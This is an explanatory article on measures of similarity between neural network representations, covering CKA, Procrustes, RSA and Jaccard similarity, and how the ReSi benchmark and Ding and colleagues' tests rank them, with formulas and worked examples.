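# Benchmarks that rank measures of similarity between neural network representations

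## What similarity measures compare, and why they need testing

A representational similarity measure is a formula that compares the internal activity of two neural networks. Both networks process the same inputs, and the formula reduces the activity of one layer from each to a single number, which should be high when the two layers represent the inputs similarly. Researchers use these numbers to study how networks change during training, how extra width or depth affects them, and how closely a small model resembles the large one it learned from. Neuroscientists use some of the same formulas to compare networks with brains.

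Dozens of similarity measures exist, and they often disagree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists 35. Researchers use benchmarks to try to find out which measures can be trusted. They assemble networks for which they already know which pairs should count as similar, compute many measures on those pairs, and rank the measures by how well the scores match that knowledge. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 measures this way, using six tests, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

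### Representations and invariance

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit produces a number for a given input, called its activation. The activations of a layer of D units on N inputs form an N × D matrix, R, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. For example, 10,000 test images and a layer of 512 units give a matrix with 10,000 rows and 512 columns.

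A similarity measure is a function that takes two such matrices and returns one number:

$$m:\ \mathbb{R}^{N\times D}\times\mathbb{R}^{N\times D'}\longrightarrow\mathbb{R}$$

Only the rows have to match, so that row 7 is the same input in both matrices. The numbers of columns, D and D′, can differ, and even when they are equal, unit 7 of one network need not correspond to unit 7 of the other. Some formulas return a distance, which shrinks as the representations become more alike. Flipping its sign turns it into a similarity.

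The main difficulty is that the columns of two representations do not correspond. A classifier's outputs avoid this problem because a given column always holds the score for the same class. The order of hidden units, however, is arbitrary, because shuffling them and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A sensible measure should therefore return the same score before and after the shuffle. A measure is called invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Such a measure cannot distinguish two representations if one of these transformations turns one into the other.

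Besides permutations of the units, the survey lists five broader kinds of change. Orthogonal transformations, R ↦ RQ with QᵀQ = I, rotate or reflect the cloud of points and preserve every distance and angle between inputs. Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number, which preserves angles and scales all distances by that number. Translation adds the same vector to every row and preserves distances. An invertible linear map, R ↦ RA with A invertible, can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it generally preserves neither distances nor angles. An affine map is an invertible linear map followed by a translation.

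Researchers disagree about how many of these a measure should ignore, and most sharply about invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer can compensate for them. If that layer multiplies R by a weight matrix W, then replacing R with RA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged. Two representations that differ only by A give the next layer the same information, so by this argument a measure should not score them as different.

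In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons why a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear transformations, including a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its N rows of activations, one per input, are linearly independent. Some invertible matrix then maps those rows onto any other N linearly independent rows of the same width. A measure invariant to all such matrices must give all these representations the same score, so it cannot distinguish between them. This situation is common in image networks. A single 112-by-112 grid of activations holds 12,544 values, while ImageNet100, one of ReSi's image datasets, supplies 5,000 test images.

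Their other reasons concern training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, progresses fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what a network learns. Networks that start from different random seeds also end up with similar large principal components (the directions along which their activations vary most). A measure invariant to every invertible linear map ignores this regularity, and scores two networks that match only in their largest components the same as two that match only in their smallest. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard operation, amounts to an invertible linear map yet changes how a network behaves.

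The argument from the next layer still holds for a trained network, since it concerns what later layers could compute. It is a weaker guide to what networks actually learn, and it fails when there are few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues chose invariance to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. They could not also have added invariance to rescaling each unit separately, because orthogonal transformations combined with separate rescalings generate every invertible linear map. According to the survey, only two of the 24 measures in ReSi, the eigenspace overlap score and GULP with the setting ReSi uses, are invariant to all invertible linear maps.

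Even rotation can change a representation in a way that matters. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the embeddings destroys the meaning of their axes, but a rotation-invariant measure would give the same score.

### Six families and four formulas

ReSi sorts its 24 measures into the survey's six families.

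| Family | Measures in ReSi | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 2 | Finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. |
| Alignment | 8 | Fits one representation onto the other, then scores the quality of the fit. |
| Representational similarity matrix (RSM) | 6 | Tabulates the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then compares the two tables. |
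| Neighbourhood | 3 | Checks how far each input keeps the same nearest neighbours from one network to the other. |
| Topology | 2 | Links nearby inputs into graphs, then compares the shapes of the graphs. |
| Descriptive statistics | 3 | Reduces each representation to one number, such as its spread, then takes the difference. |

The descriptive statistics are the crudest of these measures. Shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that no row lines up with the same input in the other, does not change their scores.

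Four measures recur in the benchmark results. In their formulas, centring a matrix means subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, takes two centred representations and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\;\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

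The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that you get the same number if you build each network's RSM from the dot products between its rows, multiply the two RSMs entry by entry, and sum. CKA is therefore an RSM measure, the cosine of the angle between the two RSMs. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor overall rescaling affects it.

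Orthogonal Procrustes belongs to the alignment family. It searches for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one representation closest to the other and reports the distance left over:

$$d(R,R')=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert RQ-R'\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^{2}+\lVert R'\rVert_F^{2}-2\lVert R^{\top}R'\rVert_{*}}$$

Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand side gives the minimum directly, so no search is needed. ReSi first centres both matrices and scales them to norm 1, so the distance lies between 0 and √2. Without the scaling, the measure would depend on the overall size of the activations, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes.

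Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. It builds an RSM for each network, lists the N(N−1)/2 entries below the diagonal, and compares the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(R,R')=s_{\text{out}}\big(v(S),\,v(S')\big)$$

S and S′ are the RSMs, v turns each into a list, and s_out is a similarity function for lists. The user chooses s_out and how to compute the entries of the RSMs. ReSi uses Pearson correlations between rows for the entries and compares the lists by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the entries. Other versions use Euclidean distances between rows, which *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) contrasts with CKA's dot products. The choice matters because rotating a representation preserves the Euclidean distances between its rows but can change their Pearson correlations.

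Jaccard similarity looks only at close neighbours. For each input i, let 𝒩(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first network and 𝒩′(i) the corresponding set in the second. The measure divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in either, and averages over all inputs:

$$J(R,R')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}'(i)|}{|\mathcal{N}(i)\cup\mathcal{N}'(i)|}$$

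ReSi uses ten neighbours and finds them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two rows. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are or on any rows beyond the tenth.

### Two measures, one pair of networks

A toy example shows how much CKA and Jaccard similarity can differ. Six inputs, A to F, pass through two networks whose layers each have a single unit, so every input is a point on a line. Cosine similarity is 1 for any two positive numbers, so the example uses Euclidean distance to find each input's nearest neighbour (k = 1).

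| Input | Position in network 1 | Position in network 2 | Nearest in network 1 | Nearest in network 2 | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | B | yes |
| B | 1 | 2 | A | C | no |
| C | 3 | 3 | B | B | yes |
| D | 20 | 20 | E | E | yes |
| E | 21 | 22 | D | F | no |
| F | 23 | 23 | E | E | yes |

With one neighbour per input, each term of the Jaccard average is either 1 or 0. Four of the six inputs keep their neighbour, which gives 4/6, or about 0.67.

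For CKA, subtract the averages, 11.33 in the first network and 11.67 in the second. With a single column the matrix products collapse to ordinary sums. The squared positions add up to 609.33 in each network, and the products of the paired positions add up to 608.67. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{608.67^{2}}{609.33\times 609.33}\approx 0.998$$

According to CKA the networks are nearly identical, but Jaccard similarity is only 0.67 because a third of the inputs have a different nearest neighbour. Both numbers are correct. The inputs form two groups 20 units apart, and the gap between the groups accounts for 600 of the 609.33 in the sum of squares. Both networks have the same gap, so CKA is close to 1 almost regardless of what changes inside the groups. Inside them, B and E each move one step, which is enough to give both a new nearest neighbour. This lowers Jaccard similarity to 0.67, and the result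 would be the same if the groups were a thousand units apart.

The other two measures agree with CKA here. The Procrustes distance is about 0.05 on its scale from 0 to 1.41, and RSA on Euclidean distances gives 0.96. All three measures use every pair of inputs, and nine of the fifteen pairs contain inputs from different groups.

Jaccard similarity can also be high when CKA is low. Suppose one network places the six inputs at 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 51, and the other places them at 0, 1, 50, 51, 10 and 11. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so Jaccard similarity is 1. But two of the three pairs have swapped positions, so CKA is about 0.02.

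*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) describes the contrast as global versus local geometry, and it also appears in real networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even across images and text. They first worked out what score unrelated representations would get by chance, by shuffling the rows of one matrix so that the inputs no longer matched. For CKA, the chance score rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks can score as similar even when their representations are unrelated. After correction, the convergence largely disappeared in global measures such as CKA, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained. On this evidence, whether large networks converge depends on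 the measure used.

Some findings hold across several measures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examined an earlier result, obtained with CKA, that networks become more similar to one another as they become more robust, and several other measures also supported it. However, the measures disagreed when inputs were separated by whether two networks made the same prediction. The global measures gave higher similarity on inputs where the predictions differed than on inputs where they agreed, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Only Jaccard similarity was slightly lower on inputs where the predictions differed.

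### Why suites arose

In principle, such disagreements could be settled by checking the measures against the truth. Until recently, measures were tested mostly by the people proposing them, each with a test of their own. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to this field along with a test in which a measure had to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds. CKA passed, but the CCA measures did not. According to Klabunde and colleagues, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) was tested by its proposers on synthetic representations with varying amounts of noise, and GULP on whether it could distinguish families of architectures. Papers proposing new measures tended to introduce new criteria rather than reuse the old ones.

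Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* how much the results depend on the choice of test. They applied two checks that look equally reasonable to PWCCA, CKA and Orthogonal Procrustes, using the language model BERT. One check tested specificity, on the premise that two copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed should have similar representations at the same depth. PWCCA failed badly, placing the seventh layer of one copy further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own copy. CKA did well, and Procrustes fell in between, distinguishing layers once they were four or five layers apart.

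The second check was for sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and recorded when each measure's distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded its distance between models trained with different seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to measure how much useful information was lost. Before any deletion, the classifier identified the sentiment of sentences with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

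| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change stands out | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did better than PWCCA on the first check but worse on the second. The classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA could distinguish the damage from ordinary variation between seeds. A paper that ran only one check would have recommended whichever measure did better on it. Ding and colleagues regarded both checks as a warm-up, because both rest on intuition about what should count as similar. The first intuition is not quite right, since changing the seed sometimes changes how well a network performs.

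There is no general fact about how similar two networks are, and better intuitions would not change that. Two image classifiers can have equal accuracy while one relies on texture and the other on shape. They can agree on ordinary photographs and disagree on blurred ones, or give the same answers after training on different data. These are all real ways for networks to be alike or different, and no formula over two matrices can track them all at once. As the survey points out, two models can also behave alike while having dissimilar representations. Ranking the measures therefore requires first choosing a respect in which the networks' similarity is known.

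One way to get a ground truth for testing a measure is to use the models' predictions. If two models differ in accuracy, or answer individual inputs differently, a good measure should score their representations as less similar. The other way is to set up the ground truth in advance, by training groups of models differently or by taking the layers of one model in order. The scores should then match the groups or the order.

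## How ReSi turns a ground truth into a ranking

ReSi uses both kinds of ground truth. Klabunde and colleagues presented it in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Four of its six authors had already written the 2023 survey. The team published its code and all the trained models, so anyone with a new measure can score it on the same networks without training any.

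### The six tests

Every network in ReSi is a classifier. The networks vary in a different way in each test, and this determines which pairs should count as more similar.

| Test | What varies | What a measure must recover | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Random seed | Pairs with closer accuracy are more similar | Spearman correlation |
| Output difference | Random seed (same models) | Pairs with closer predictions are more similar | Spearman correlation |
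| Label randomisation | Share of random labels in the training data | Which models belong to the same group | Conformity rate, AUPRC |
| Shortcut affinity | How often an added clue reveals the right label | Which models belong to the same group | Conformity rate, AUPRC |
| Augmentation | How heavily the training inputs are distorted | Which models belong to the same group | Conformity rate, AUPRC |
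| Layer monotonicity | Depth within one model | Closer layers are more similar | Conformity rate, Spearman correlation |

For each architecture and dataset, the accuracy and output tests use ten models that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. How much the seed changes depends on the architecture. The graph networks and most of the vision networks start from random weights. The language models were already trained on large amounts of text, and the team only fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on a small task. Fine-tuning doesn't change BERT much, so the team started from different pretrained copies of BERT in a public set of 25. ALBERT, SmolLM2 and the vision transformers each have a single pretrained starting point.

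ReSi includes the output test because equally accurate models can make different predictions. Two models that are each 80% accurate have an accuracy difference of zero, but they disagree on 40% of the test set if they make their mistakes on entirely different inputs.

For the label, shortcut and augmentation tests, ReSi trained a group of five models at each of several strengths of an intervention. In the label test, it replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. In the shortcut test, it added a clue to each input, such as a dot whose colour indicates the image's class, and varied how often the clue was correct. In the augmentation test, it distorted the training inputs, for example by adding noise to images or deleting edges from graphs.

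These groups are a valid ground truth only if the intervention changed the models. The team checked this by comparing the groups' accuracies on held-out data, and dropped groups whose accuracies were not clearly different. For example, in the graph version of the label test, networks trained with more than 25% random labels had learned almost nothing about the true labels, so the team kept only the groups with 0%, 25% and 100% random labels. Most settings (combinations of test, dataset and architecture) had three groups left. Five had two, all with language models: the label test for SmolLM2 on both datasets, and the augmentation test for ALBERT on both and for BERT on one.

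The layer test uses the order of a network's layers instead of such groups. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, so neighbouring layers should be more similar than distant ones.

### Networks and datasets

| Domain | Architectures | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, P-GNN | Cora and OGBN-Arxiv (papers linked by citations), Flickr (images linked by shared properties) |
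| Language | BERT, ALBERT, SmolLM2-1.7B | SST2 (sentiment of sentences from film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) |
| Vision | ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet101, VGG11, VGG19, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/32 | ImageNet100 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes each) |

The graph networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT compute each node's representation from its neighbours, while P-GNN also uses the node's position in the whole graph. BERT and ALBERT are older language models of moderate size, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, is small for a modern language model. ResNets and VGGs are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The two ViTs are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

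P-GNN needs so much memory that the team could run it only on Cora. That leaves 30 pairings of architecture and dataset: ten for graphs, six for language and fourteen for vision. Six tests on each pairing would make 180 settings, and the published tables cover 175.

The five gaps are all in the augmentation test. P-GNN has no augmentation test because deleting edges changes the distances between nodes, which the network relies on. Klabunde and colleagues did not implement the test for SmolLM2 on either dataset. The two vision transformers have no augmentation scores on CIFAR-100. The paper says both were excluded from this test because the models' groups did not separate, yet the results tables contain augmentation scores for both on ImageNet100. The paper also describes ALBERT on SST2 as excluded, but the tables contain augmentation scores for it. These scores are less trustworthy than the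 others because the models failed the check that justifies the ground truth.

### Why the last layer

In every test except the layer test, ReSi compares representations from the last hidden layer, which feeds the classifier. A model's predictions derive directly from this layer, so the team could use them to check what the representation contains. For example, if a model's accuracy falls when the coloured dots become random, its last layer must carry information from the dots. The team could not check an earlier layer this way, because a model's predictions don't show at what depth it began to use the dots.

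The check is limited even at the last layer, because models that behave alike can have dissimilar representations. The results also do not show that a measure that does well on last layers would do equally well on middle ones.

A language model produces a row of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), but a similarity measure needs one row per input. ReSi uses the row of a special token that the classifier reads for BERT and ALBERT, and the row of the final token for SmolLM2. It also repeats the BERT and ALBERT tests using the average of all token rows.

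### Scoring against predictions

Ten models form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. For each pair, the accuracy test uses the similarity of the representations and the absolute difference between the accuracies. The output test replaces the accuracy difference with a finer quantity, either disagreement or the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Disagreement is the share of inputs for which the two models choose different classes. JSD compares the probabilities that the models assign to all the classes, and is zero when these are identical.

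The Spearman correlation then compares two orderings of the 45 pairs, one from most to least similar and the other from smallest to largest difference in behaviour. If no values are tied, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{p} d_p^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

where n is the number of pairs being compared and d_p is the gap between pair p's positions in the two orderings.

Take three models, X, Y and Z, with accuracies of 80%, 81% and 85%. The accuracy differences are 1 point for XY, 4 for YZ and 5 for XZ. Suppose a measure gives similarities of 0.9 for XY, 0.8 for XZ and 0.7 for YZ. XY comes first in both orderings, but XZ and YZ swap places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A perfect match would give 1, and a random measure would average 0.

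The published tables mark statistically significant correlations, but these marks need some caution because the 45 pairs of ten models are not independent observations. Each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model can shift nine points at once. A standard significance test assumes the pairs are independent and therefore overstates the evidence.

### Scoring against groups

For the three group tests, the conformity rate is the share of comparisons in which a model is more similar to a member of its own group than to a member of another. Formally, if R and R′ come from the same group and R* from a different one, the measure should satisfy

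$$m(R,R^{*})<m(R,R')$$

Consider two groups of two models, {A1, A2} and {B1, B2}. The table lists their six pairs in order of similarity.

| Pair | Similarity | Same group? | Share of same-group pairs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| A1–B1 | 0.7 | no | 1/2 |
| B1–B2 | 0.6 | yes | 2/3 |
| A1–B2 | 0.5 | no | 2/4 |
| A2–B1 | 0.5 | no | 2/5 |
| A2–B2 | 0.4 | no | 2/6 |

Each model has one partner in its own group and two models in the other, which makes eight comparisons. A1 and A2 have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, higher than any of their similarities to B1 and B2, so all four of their comparisons are correct. Both of B2's comparisons are also correct, because its similarity to B1 is 0.6 and its similarities to the A models are 0.5 and 0.4. The only error is that B1 is more similar to A1 (0.7) than to its partner B2 (0.6). The conformity rate is 7/8, or about 0.88.

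Klabunde and colleagues note that the ratio of different-group to same-group pairs can bias the conformity rate, so they add a second score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It measures how well the similarities detect same-group pairs. A pair is predicted to be same-group if its similarity is above a chosen cutoff. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs that are above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is 1 if every same-group pair has a higher similarity than every different-group pair.

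A common way to compute this area is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the points where a same-group pair appears. In the example these are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83.

The two scores can differ by much more than this. The conformity rate only compares pairs that share a model, whereas AUPRC ranks all pairs in a single list. Suppose there are three groups, A, B and C, with two models each. The similarity between the two models in a group is 0.9 for A and C, and 0.5 for B. Models in A have a similarity of 0.6 to models in C, and models in B have a similarity of 0.3 to all models outside B. Every model is closest to its own partner, so the conformity rate is 1. But in the single list, the four pairs that mix A and C come before the pair inside B, so the average precision drops to 0.81. Measures therefore get a higher AUPRC when one cutoff works for all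 the groups.

The layer test also has a conformity rate, with a different rule. For layers i ≤ j < k ≤ l of one model,

$$m(R^{(i)},R^{(l)})\le m(R^{(j)},R^{(k)})$$

For example, layers 2 and 3 must be at least as similar as layers 1 and 4, which lie on either side of them. ReSi supplements this rate with a Spearman correlation between the similarity of two layers and the number of steps separating them.

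### What a random measure scores

A measure that assigns similarities at random has an average conformity rate of 0.5 in the group tests, regardless of the number of groups, because in each comparison the same-group pair is as likely as the different-group pair to get the higher similarity.

The chance level of AUPRC depends on the number of groups. Two groups of five models contain 2 × 10 = 20 same-group pairs and 5 × 5 = 25 different-group pairs. In a random ordering, about 20/45 of the pairs above any cutoff belong to the same group, so precision stays near 0.44. Three groups contain 30 same-group pairs and 75 different-group pairs, which puts the chance level near 30/105, or 0.29. (For average precision, the exact averages are slightly higher, 0.49 and 0.31, because it includes the precision only at the ranks where a same-group pair appears.) An AUPRC of 0.45 is no better than guessing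 with two groups but well above chance with three, so AUPRC values from settings with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

These levels follow from the definition, but the published scores suggest lower ones for AUPRC. The two groups did not separate in ALBERT's augmentation test on SST2, so its scores are roughly what guessing would produce. The conformity rates range from 0.40 to 0.59, as expected, but the AUPRC values have a median of 0.34, and 22 of the 23 are below 0.44.

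A measure that gives every pair the same similarity is a cleaner check, because its AUPRC equals the share of same-group pairs. Uniformity difference, one of the descriptive statistics, seems to do this on the vision transformers. In the label test on ImageNet100, which has three groups, its AUPRC is 0.17 rather than the expected 0.29.

Both results make sense if the calculation counted each different-group pair twice, once in each direction. The share of same-group pairs would then be 20/70, or 0.29, with two groups and 30/180, or 0.17, with three. Klabunde and colleagues do not describe this double counting, so it is only an inference from their numbers, but it suggests comparing the published AUPRC values with 0.29 and 0.17. The order of the measures within a setting should change little, because the same counting applies to all of them.

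The two conformity rules treat constant scores differently. The group tests require a strict inequality, so a tie counts as a failure, while the layer test accepts ties. On the same vision transformers and dataset, uniformity difference has a conformity rate of 0 in the label test and 1 in the layer test. Its Spearman correlation in the layer test is undefined, as one would expect if all its similarities were identical.

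### From scores to ranks

AUPRC and Spearman correlation are on different scales, so Klabunde and colleagues rank the measures within each setting, from 1 for the best score down to 24, instead of averaging the scores. They do not specify which score decides the rank when a test has more than one, but their summary table uses JSD for the output test, AUPRC for the group tests and Spearman correlation for the layer test.

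Tied measures all receive the best rank of their group. In the shortcut test with ResNet18 on ImageNet100, twelve measures have an AUPRC of 1.00. If these are exact ties, all twelve rank first. The next three measures, at 0.99, share rank 13.

The ranks depend only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. In that shortcut test, a difference of 0.01 lowers a measure by twelve places. In the label test with BERT on SST2, the fourth-ranked measure has an AUPRC of 0.86 and the fifth 0.64, so a difference of 0.22 lowers a measure by one place. A rank also doesn't show whether the underlying score was good. If every measure is close to chance in some setting, one of them still ranks first, and that rank counts as much as a first place earned with a perfect score.

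Two of the 24 measures, Orthogonal Procrustes and the angular shape metric, are almost guaranteed to tie. Both fit two representations to each other in the same way, but Orthogonal Procrustes gives the remaining distance and the angular shape metric gives the remaining angle. For representations of norm 1, the distance grows whenever the angle does, so the two measures order any set of pairs identically. Apart from rounding, they receive the same rank everywhere, and the measure below them ranks one place lower than it would if only one of them were included.

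Some measures have no rank in some settings because the calculation failed numerically or took too long. PWCCA, for instance, has no score for five of the seven vision networks in the label test on CIFAR-100. For each domain, ReSi orders the measures by their median rank, taken only over the settings where each measure worked.

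## Tests against what the models predict

Ding and colleagues based their two warm-up checks on intuitions about which changes to a network matter. In the main part of their 2021 paper, they tested measures against the networks' behaviour. The more two representations differ in how well they support predictions, the further apart a measure should place them. ReSi's accuracy test roughly follows this protocol.

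### Distance from the best representation

The procedure of Ding and colleagues starts with a collection of representations and a function f that gives each of them a number, usually an accuracy. The representation with the highest accuracy serves as the reference, A. For every other representation B, they compute two quantities,

$$|f(A)-f(B)|\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(A,B)$$

where d is the distance according to the measure being tested. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the two lists.

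They used two kinds of accuracy as f. For a single layer, f is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations while the network stays fixed. For a whole model, f is its accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

Measuring every distance from the best model avoids comparing poor models with each other. Two poor models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, and their representations may then be very far apart, even further than either is from a good model's.

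The main comparison covers Orthogonal Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA. It contains 30,480 examples, although 26,600 of them come from a single task with corrupted images. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| What varies | Accuracy used | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment (SST2) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
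| BERT: deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment (SST2) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: layer and seed | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
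| ResNet-14: layer and seed | Probe, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no image scores because the layers had more units than there were inputs. On the language tasks, Procrustes never scores lowest, and its average is 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes, a classical measure that researchers had often overlooked, was the most consistent of the three. But the gaps between the averages are small, and CKA and Procrustes score almost the same on images.

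Correlations vary much more between rows than between measures. They are highest where the representations come from different depths or have lost components, because both changes strongly affect the probe. In the rows that vary depth, a measure can do well largely by assigning low similarity to layers that are far apart in the network.

The models in the HANS row differ only in their fine-tuning seed. HANS contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, so a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong. The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this variation, although they were computed only from representations of ordinary sentences. Part of the sensitivity to the seed, which had looked like a defect in the warm-up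 check, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. Ding and colleagues resampled the data 2,000 times and found that PWCCA beat Procrustes, and Procrustes beat CKA, at most layers.

The two hardest language tasks use 100 smaller BERT models, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. No measure's correlation exceeds 0.24 on either task, and on numerical reasoning the correlations at most layers are not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: accuracy varies less than it does on HANS, and it may be hard for a measure to account for both sources of randomness at once. They published these tasks as a challenge for future measures, and researchers proposing newer measures have since tried them.

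### Why the three measures respond differently

The pattern is easier to explain in a simplified case, where two representations have the same principal directions and differ only in how far the inputs spread along each one. These spreads are the singular values of the two representation matrices. Ding and colleagues showed that the squared Procrustes distance then equals the sum of squared differences between the normalised singular values. CKA depends on products of the squared singular values, so the largest values dominate it. The differences don't affect the CCA measures as long as no singular value is zero.

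For example, suppose one representation has singular values 10, 3 and 3, and the other has 10, 3 and 1. The third singular value is a third as large in the second representation.

| Measure | Score | Score for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.997 | 1 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (distance, at most 1.41) | 0.18 | 0 |

Procrustes shows the problem most clearly if the third direction holds information that the classifier needs, but CKA's low sensitivity to that direction is appropriate if it holds mostly noise from the random seed. PWCCA fails because small noisy directions can weigh heavily in its average of correlations. Neither high nor low sensitivity to small directions is an advantage in every application, which is why CKA ranks first in the rows that vary depth and last on deleted components.

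### Information that the network uses

A probe is an imperfect ground truth because it shows that a classifier could extract information from a layer, but the rest of the network may not use that information. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, addressed this by ablating, or disabling, groups of units. They recorded the resulting changes in the network's own performance and in linear decodability, the accuracy that a linear classifier can reach using the layer's activations.

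Decodability and performance are different targets for a similarity measure. Suppose a layer encodes the colour of an object, but later layers classify the object by shape alone. Disabling the units that carry colour makes colour harder to decode but leaves the network's answers unchanged. A measure that reacts strongly to the missing units would track decodability well and performance badly.

Hayne and colleagues found that every measure they tested was more sensitive to decodable features than to network performance. As in the earlier results, Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for performance than for decodable features. The high correlations with probes therefore overstate how well the measures track what a network does.

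### ReSi's accuracy and output tests

ReSi compares models through their own predictions, with no probe. Let O be the table of a model's outputs, with one row per input and one probability per class, and let q(O) be the model's accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues define the target of the accuracy test as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}(O,O')=|q(O)-q(O')|$$

For the output test, the formula for disagreement is

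$$\Delta_{\mathrm{Dis}}(O,O')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_j O_{i,j}\neq\arg\max_j O'_{i,j}\}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two sets of probabilities, p and q, lie from their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac12\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac12\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

Klabunde and colleagues average the divergence over all inputs and halve the result, which doesn't affect the ranking of the pairs:

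$$\Delta_{\mathrm{JSD}}(O,O')=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}(O_i\,\|\,O'_i)$$

Disagreement and JSD can order the same cases in opposite ways, because disagreement counts only whether two models choose different classes, while JSD measures how much their probabilities differ. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to a sentence being positive. They choose the same class, so the sentence adds nothing to their disagreement, but its JSD is 0.063. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the models choose different classes, but the JSD is only 0.0002.

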